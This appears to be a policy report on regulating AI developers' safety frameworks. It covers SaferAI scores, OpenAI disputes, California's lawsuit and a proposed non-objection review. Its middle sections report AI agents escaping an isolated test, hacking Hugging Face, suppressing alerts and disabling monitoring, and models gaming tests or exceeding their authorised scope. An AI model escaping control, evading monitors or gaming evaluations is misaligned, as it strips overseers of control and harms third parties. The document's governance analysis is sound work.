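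By early October 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or recall under these powers. The AI Office may have requested documents, since the Commission need not publish such requests. Two months is also a short time for an investigation, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of how strict the Office will be.

### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

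In practice, a company that wants to launch a chatbot on its own model first assesses it against a national standard, which began as a technical document in 2024. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

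The company sends the results, with documents such as its list of blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the file, can test the model themselves and can ask for changes. They then pass the file to the national office. Once the filing is complete, the regulator adds the service to a public list. It counted 302 such services by the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on a model already on the list usually go through a simpler local registration.

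This procedure is in effect prior approval, although its Chinese name means "filing" and the Interim Measures do not describe it as a licence. A company cannot properly offer the service to the public until officials have accepted the file, and they look at how well the model performed. The Interim Measures give officials no deadline for a decision on the model, a weakness shared by the American regulators' crypto reviews.

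China's system is of limited use as a precedent for reviewing safety frameworks. The standard lists 31 risks, and most concern the content a service might produce or the rights it might infringe, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Officials do not review a company's policy on what it will do if a future model becomes able to help with a biological weapon or evade control. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, whereas the laws of the three American states and the EU Code all try to cover some risks from internal use. Still, the Chinese system shows that officials can examine hundreds of AI services before launch, at least when they test for a fixed list of faults.

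### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no comparable law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes its approach as largely voluntary and industry-led. Several bills that would go further have not passed Congress. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

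The accord uses none of the four forms of review, because it gives no official the power to require a company to submit a policy or to object to one. The external auditor could still be useful if its findings became public, since a company that had promised an audit would find a bad one awkward to explain. But a company could dismiss its auditor or leave the accord without breaking any law, whereas Illinois will require a company that dismisses its auditor to hire another.

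## Whether AI developers follow their safety frameworks

The four questions about a bank's policy also apply to AI developers' safety frameworks: whether the framework is well designed, whether the company has adopted it, whether staff carry it out, and whether it reduces the risk. The best evidence is about design, because anyone can read the frameworks. Evidence about practice comes mostly from complaints, a lawsuit and companies' own disclosures, and there is hardly any evidence about whether the frameworks reduce the risk.

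### What the frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had done so, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Six others, including Mistral AI, had still not published a framework.

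A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each was, then gave equal weight to four groups of criteria. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, or 34% overall.

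| Group of criteria | Median score | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision any company had written on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that already exist. The gap is widest in governance, where developers could adopt the risk officers, board committees and auditors used in older industries. Analysing AI risks, by contrast, may need methods that nobody has developed yet.

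All twelve frameworks were weak in some places. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already listed. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms that outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The researchers read only the frameworks, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. A company with strong internal practices would score badly if its public document was short, and a company that promised a great deal would score well even if it ignored those promises. The researchers checked whether each company had a danger threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. They deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

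Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but without the governance criteria both would average about 23%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, though the researchers disclosed this.

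The scores show that companies' commitments are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies have kept them. This affects all the evidence about what companies do in practice, because the companies that attract complaints may simply be those that made specific commitments.

### Who has the job

Most of the companies have decided who approves a release, and ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for describing how they make release decisions. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer who is responsible for the framework, approves relevant training and release decisions, and makes sure the work has enough resources.

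OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, but the board can reverse their decision. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Their frameworks don't give anyone a role like that of City National's auditors. The companies may still have people in that role, since a public framework need not describe the whole organisation.

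### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is "High" for cybersecurity if it could help people do serious harm by hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level, but chose to treat it as High. The company had promised not to release a High model without safeguards (Fortune, 2026), and it applied several, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

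The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that these were not enough. It said the framework also required safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI disputed this reading (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

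OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It had assumed that the model might be dangerous at hacking because it could not be sure, yet it accepted these imperfect tests as enough to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own.

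Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the Midas Project had a fair point that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, and so settled a doubtful question in its own favour when the answer mattered commercially. A bank in a similar position could have asked its examiner beforehand, and the examiner could have disagreed.

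The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI nine months later over a different event.

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. A promise to publish is much easier to check than a promise about safeguards, because outsiders can see whether the document has been published. xAI had similarly released Grok 4 in 2025 without the usual report on its tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

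### Isolation and monitoring in July 2026

The event behind the lawsuit is better evidence of what OpenAI does in practice, because it tested controls that the company had said it was using. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days.

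The isolation failed, and the monitoring did not make up for it. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had also ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

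In October, OpenAI itself reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks.

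A safety control can fail even when the developer follows its policy. If OpenAI built the isolated environment it had described and the agents still escaped, staff followed the policy, but it was too weak. Staff did not follow the policy if OpenAI had promised constant oversight and nobody was watching. The state alleges both kinds of failure, and the second would be the clearer breach.

Critics also asked whether OpenAI should have been running the tests at all. Its framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue on a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project both told Fortune (2026) that the July models seemed to meet the definition of Critical. But OpenAI classifies its own models, and the requirement applies only once it rates a model Critical. The first model it gave that rating was GPT-6 Astra, in September. A company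 can therefore postpone its strictest duties, without openly breaking any of them, by classifying a model late.

Other companies had such problems too. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions a letter in which attorneys general from both parties warned Congress about serious cyber incidents at several leading AI developers. More is known about OpenAI partly because Hugging Face caught it and OpenAI then published a good deal.

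### California's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the July attack. He served a subpoena on 1 October and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. No court had ruled on these allegations by mid-November.

The state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, which makes frameworks binding in California, did not cover the July attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and State Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a mistake. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so it gives the state another way to act on a company's statements about safety.

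The fines would probably matter less than the other remedies. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, though the state could argue for a much higher count. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

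OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and faster intervention. These corrections are sensible, but OpenAI's account does not show how well they work. A bank would have to show its examiners that such corrections worked and kept working.

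### Promises that developers kept

Outsiders hear about broken promises more often than kept ones, so complaints and lawsuits are a biased sample of how developers behave. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could easily have used that uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Whatever one thinks of the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI likewise accepted limits on access to the model without proof that they were needed.

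In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that a bad test result can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI shelved the model because of its safety framework, since the company was under investigation at the time and had commercial and legal reasons to avoid another incident.

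OpenAI has also met a condition that officials set. In October 2025 California agreed not to object to the company's restructuring, on certain conditions. Under one of them, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the business's board. The foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

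*OpenAI Report Card* argues that this met the minimum but not the intent, since only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now independent of the business in this way. It may be right about the intent, but the condition specified a number and a date, so even the company's critics agree that OpenAI met it. There is no such agreement about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Changing a promise before it applies

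A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of several frameworks:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that would oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Gave a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a danger threshold | Gives no figure |
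| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | The company may show them unredacted documents |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | May notify law enforcement |
| Anthropic | Would pause, even on its own, if it lacked adequate safeguards | No longer promises to pause on its own |

Some of these changes may reflect better judgement, and internal practice may not have changed. Google DeepMind and xAI did not clearly explain their changes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies were correcting their frameworks or weakening their commitments.

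In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained the change with what Stelling and colleagues call extensive public reasoning. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for linking safeguards to competitors' behaviour is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone while less careful ones carry on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors used weaker safeguards. Anthropic had already accepted part of this argument in the previous version of its framework, where it said it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the total risk.

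Some researchers object that such provisions could weaken standards across the industry. If one company drops a safeguard, a second can cite that to justify doing the same, and the first has no reason to restore it. Google DeepMind's latest framework also allows the company to justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors, so this could happen without any company breaking its own rules.

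SB 53 allows a company to rewrite a promise before it applies, and a company that does so has not broken the promise. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it is supposed to hold when pausing becomes expensive, so withdrawing it beforehand removes the protection that others were relying on.

The timing of a change to a threshold is probably the best clue to its purpose. A company that revises a threshold when no model is near it has little to gain and may simply have learned something. A revision made after a model has crossed the threshold deserves more suspicion. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI broke no final commitment, because the thresholds were only in a draft. But the sequence resembles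 JPMorgan's in 2012, when it got back under a risk limit by changing how it measured the risk.

### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company has followed its framework, for example by running the tests it promised, sending the results to the right people and applying the required safeguards before release. In outside testing, by contrast, experts examine the model itself and might find, for example, that it can help with a cyberattack.

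In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company committed to an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's capabilities without judging whether the report was right. G42 promised an annual external audit of its compliance. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and some outside testing of its safeguards, but not an audit of whether it follows its framework.

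The frameworks contain little about what reviewers may see. Only xAI specified levels of access. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference. A company that commissions a voluntary review presumably also pays for it, so it can choose a lenient reviewer or keep an unwelcome conclusion private. Wells Fargo withheld documents from its consultant even though regulators had ordered the review, and a reviewer is in a weaker position when no regulator has ordered one.

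After the July attack, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. That helps to explain the failure, but the independent reports on the attack were not meant to review compliance. A compliance review would also have to examine OpenAI's managers, including what they had promised and what they knew beforehand.

Even the Attorney General has had trouble getting this information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The lawsuit may bring out more, because courts can order a company to hand over documents. That could take years, whereas a bank examiner could have asked for the same documents before the tests began.

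In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal duties. Since then, the European Commission has gained its enforcement powers and Illinois has passed its audit law. But the audits it requires are more than a year away, so for now most outside checks in the United States depend on what a company agrees to show.

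### Whether the frameworks reduce risk

A company could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model. The frameworks rely heavily on tests before release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests have become less reliable. Models now more often recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them, so a test may miss a dangerous capability. A compliance reviewer would still find that the company had run the test and got the result its framework required.

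No one has studied AI developers the way economists studied German banks, by comparing thousands of predictions with what later happened. The worst harms that the frameworks are meant to prevent have been too rare to count, and a year without them could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models were not yet dangerous enough, or that the company was lucky.

Smaller failures are frequent enough to count. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control could be a useful start, but it means little without the number of tests. Eighty losses would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but 0.008% in a million. OpenAI would also have to keep the same definition over time, since better monitoring finds more incidents and can make a safer company look worse. With both numbers from before and after July, outsiders could begin to judge whether OpenAI's new controls work.

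## Designing a non-objection procedure for AI safety frameworks

To judge whether a developer's controls work, an outsider needs figures that only the developer has, such as how many tests it ran and how often they went wrong. A bank supervisor can demand similar figures and delay a plan until the bank provides them. Several recent proposals would give officials or outside reviewers more power over AI developers, but only one comes close to letting an official reject a safety framework before a company adopts it.

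### The proposals

Wills proposes a law forbidding companies to train models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports, observing internal meetings and passing good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. Wills does not describe a formal decision on each framework, but a supervisor who can delay a release until the company makes changes can in effect reject the company's framework.

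*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) deals with the earlier question of whom the law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, instead of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, but their argument favours reviewing frameworks, because a framework can cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as sabotage by an employee.

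Several plans from 2026 copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed versions of the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop another. In Thomas's own design, the body would write common safety rules for the industry, audit developers and test models before deployment, including models used only internally. A government agency would approve the rules or send them back, but Thomas does not describe any review of the frameworks that companies write for themselves.

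Anthropic has privately shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and its models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent, about as large as the catastrophes that California's law covers, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

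Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum contents for safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, which is more than Illinois will require of its auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the bill, H.R. 9925.

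The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the proposed corrections were enough. The Under Secretary would receive this opinion within 30 days of the original report but would not have to decide anything. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the corrections, though the Under Secretary's rules might.

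The Attorney General could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day if its framework left out required contents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

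The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in the same areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November.

California is considering stricter rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Length News. Licensed verifiers would give officials their unredacted findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control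 of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could challenge it in court.

The recommendations need legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office.

| Proposal | Could an official reject a framework before the company adopts it? | What officials could stop |
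|---|---|---|
| Supervision | In effect, by requiring changes or delaying a release | Releases and, in extreme cases, the company's licensed work |
| Regulating companies instead of models | Left open | Left open |
| A body like FINRA | No, only the body's common rules | A model already in use, after a major violation |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A model, if a judge agrees that serious harm is near |
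| FRONTIER Act | No | A model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's recommendations | Not in the published summaries | A model in an emergency, and some use of AI to build AI |

### Evaluators inside companies

Developers have also started to let outsiders work in their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant systems, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,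 which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

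An embedded evaluator can't reject a framework, and the company that invited it can end the arrangement. But an evaluator embedded at Anthropic for three weeks found weaknesses that no one could have found by reading the company's published framework. A regulator with the power to object would need this kind of evidence.

### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, and none of the proposals above contains it. It requires written non-objection, so the company has to wait for an answer. The numbers come from rules for banks, clearing houses and AI developers in the EU, although some steps use them for a new purpose.

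| Step | Illustrative rule | Where the number or method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The developer submits its framework within 120 days of coming under the law | City National's deadline for its action plan |
| Completeness check | Officials return an incomplete framework within five business days | The time the EU Code gives a developer to hand over its framework |
| Review | Officials answer within 60 days, and may take another 60 once if the issues are novel or complex | Section 806(e), on important clearing houses |
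| Outcome | Non-objection, conditional non-objection or objection | The Fed's capital reviews |
| Correction or resubmission | The developer has 90 days | The Fed's first deadline for Wells Fargo to try again |
| Validation | The developer reports after 90 days and then every quarter, and officials test whether each correction works and lasts | City National's order |
| Sanction | Officials limit the developer's growth, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Wells Fargo's asset cap and the EU's AI Act |

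Officials would review the framework rather than each model. Once they stated that they did not object, the company could release any model that met the framework's conditions without asking again. Until then, it could not release a more capable model but could keep offering its existing ones, as City National could continue its existing business.

The completeness check would catch a framework that had no danger thresholds or didn't specify who receives test results. Wells Fargo waited 34 days to learn that its first plans were incomplete, and a shorter check would have let it start again a month earlier.

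A question from officials would not restart the 60 days, although it can restart the review period for clearing houses. If officials needed longer, they would have to use their one extension and give a reason. If they still missed the deadline, the company would keep waiting, but the agency would have to publish a list of late answers and the company could ask a court to order a decision.

If the completeness check takes a full week, the company gets its answer on day 67. If officials object, the company resubmits on day 157 and gets a second answer on day 224. If officials use the extension both times, the second answer comes on day 344, almost a year after the first submission.

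Officials could give a conditional non-objection to a framework with good tests but no clear rule about who acts on the results. They would object if a company planned to run powerful agents internally without saying how it would monitor them. A condition should also block any activity that the weakness makes dangerous. For example, a company that hasn't shown that its filters stop requests for help with biological weapons should get 90 days to improve them only if it holds back the models that could give that help.

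Embedded evaluators could do much of the validation. Suppose a company says its monitors catch every agent that tries to leave an isolated test environment. Evaluators could stage 60 escape attempts of different kinds. If the monitors miss 5% of such attempts, the evaluators would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### Changes to an accepted framework

A company should be able to tighten its safeguards immediately and tell officials afterwards, within the five business days that the EU Code allows for updates. This would avoid the delay to improvements that City National faced. If the company wants to loosen its safeguards, it should have to wait for non-objection.

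Companies will describe most changes as improvements, so the law would need to define what counts as weakening a framework. The definition should include removing a commitment, raising a danger threshold, and replacing "will" with "may", as xAI did with its promise to notify law enforcement. If a company strengthens one safeguard and weakens another in the same revision, it should submit the weakening change separately. Otherwise officials would have to decide whether better cybersecurity makes up for less testing.

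A change to a test can be hard to classify because the new test may be better or may just give a more convenient result, as JPMorgan's new risk model did in 2012. The company could run both tests for a while and report both results, so that officials could see whether the new test had moved an AI model below a threshold.

A company that needs permission to drop a safeguard may be reluctant to try it in the first place. To avoid this, officials could let companies label a new safeguard as a trial with a fixed end date. The company could then let it lapse without permission, as long as the trial had not replaced an existing safeguard.

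Some changes that weaken a safety framework can't wait 60 days. A company might discover that a safety filter is exposing customers' private messages and need to switch it off that night. The emergency rule for important clearing houses, which lets them act first and notify their regulator within 24 hours, could work for these changes if the company also had to tell the regulator what it was doing in place of the filter.

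### Judging without loss data

Bank examiners have decades of data on loans that went bad, and in some years the Fed could compare more than 30 banks. AI reviewers would have almost no data on catastrophes and few companies to compare, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten firms working at the frontier in the United States. A reviewer might therefore mistake a well-written policy for a good one.

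This problem is serious under the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Nobody can currently tell a 0.2% chance from a 5% chance for this kind of event, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite answers.

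Reviewers can still find many problems without estimating such a probability. The Fed found that some banks had identified a risk and then left it out of their crisis scenarios, and reviewers of AI frameworks could look for the same mistake. If a company lists sabotage by its own AI agents as a danger, reviewers can check whether any test covers it and whether a bad result would change what the company does. If companies had to use the same definitions, reviewers could also count and compare their frequent small failures, such as agents escaping from test environments.

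This is enough to reject a careless framework, but it won't show whether a careful company has put its danger threshold in the right place. Non-objection suits this situation better than approval because officials vouch for less.

### Reviews that take longer than the technology allows

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by about 40% during a 60-day review and about sevenfold during the 344 days of the slowest case above. A longer task isn't necessarily a more dangerous one, but by the time officials finished reviewing a framework, the company could easily have built a model that the framework's writers did not expect.

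A framework becomes outdated more slowly than a description of a model because its main promises are conditional. A company might promise that if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, only vetted customers will have access to it. That promise applies no matter when the company builds such a model. The tests for these capabilities are likely to become outdated sooner, so companies should be able to add harder ones without waiting for the regulator's review.

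Conditional promises don't help with a danger that nobody listed. All twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed were weak on looking for new kinds of risk. Officials could object to a framework for this weakness alone, and could require a fresh review when a company found a serious risk outside its framework. They would also need an emergency power like those in the FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations, because reviewing a document can't stop an agent that has already escaped.

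### Vague promises and false assurance

Enforcing a company's promises gives it a reason to write vague ones, as the California law shows. Review before adoption addresses this directly, because officials can send back a policy that says "where appropriate" and ask the company to specify when. They could also ask why a company had not matched a provision that a competitor already followed. SaferAI's scores suggest that officials could request many improvements this way before demanding anything that no company already does.

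A company could still keep its written promises while delaying a test because the result might trigger costly safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer found the same incentive in management-based regulation. The framework should therefore specify when each test happens, for instance before employees start using a model for their own work. Otherwise a company could classify a model late, as critics say OpenAI did.

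A non-objection could also mislead the public. The OCC told Summit that a non-objection was not an endorsement, but few customers of an AI company would read such a notice. The company would also be tempted to advertise its framework as "government reviewed". Banning such advertising would help, as would publishing the weaknesses that officials had asked the company to correct. The law could also bar companies from using a non-objection as a defence if the framework fails and someone sues.

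Officials who have let a framework stand may be slow to admit later, even to themselves, that it was weak. Having different staff check how the framework works in practice would reduce this risk, though in a small agency those staff would probably still share an office and a boss with the original reviewers.

### Capture, arbitrary decisions and leaks

Wills expects that officials may become too deferential to companies that could pay them far more. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year. Suppose ten developers each submit three documents a year, and each document takes 40 reviewer-days. That is 1,200 days of work, or six reviewers working 200 days each. At that salary, they would cost about $6 million a year. Validation would need more people, but the cost would still be small for companies that spend billions on AI.

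The pay scale is a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Wills suggests that agencies can attract people by offering public service and real decision-making authority. Thomas doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn $1 million, and prefers a private body partly for that reason. But a private body has its own risk of capture, so Thomas would give independent board members two or three more seats than the industry.

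Outside evaluators face similar pressure. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor's experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This reform seems cheap and sensible. Auditors would still want to please whoever assigned them, but officials gain less than the company from a lenient report.

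Officials may also be too harsh, or harsh only towards companies they dislike. Thomas writes that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A formal procedure would at least have given the companies a deadline, written reasons and a court to appeal to.

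It would also give a hostile administration a new way to hurt a company, because officials could object to a good framework. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so no American agency would be safe from political pressure. The FRONTIER Act offers a model for appeals. A company that requests a hearing on a provisional emergency order gets a decision within 30 days, and the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. An objection to a framework should meet the same test.

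Wills warns that sharing secrets with an agency also makes the agency a target for hackers. A framework is fairly safe to share, and developers already give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies. Evidence from inside the company is more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators read it on the company's premises, under supervision, and wait for an agreed period before joining a competitor. Embedded evaluators may pose less risk of leaks than remote ones, because the company does not have to send its most sensitive material anywhere.

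### What could play the part of the asset cap

The Fed stopped Wells Fargo from growing but let it keep serving its customers. This made the cap painful for managers and tolerable for almost everyone else. An AI regulator would need something similar, and each candidate has a cost:

| Candidate | What it would cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No release of more capable models | The company loses sales and its customers wait for better products | The company can still use the models internally |
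| A cap on computing power for training | Research slows down, including research on safety | Computing power is hard to define and a poor guide to danger |
| A cap on using AI to build AI | The company develops new models more slowly | Outsiders can't check it without access to the company |
| Suspension of existing models | Customers lose a service they may depend on | Officials may hesitate to use it |
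| Daily fines | The company loses money | It can pay and carry on |

The cap on computing power looks most like the asset cap, but assets are much easier to count than computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a company should count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed training run twice if it restarts from an earlier point. A company under a cap would have good reason to argue about these questions, and might also try to build a stronger model with less computing.

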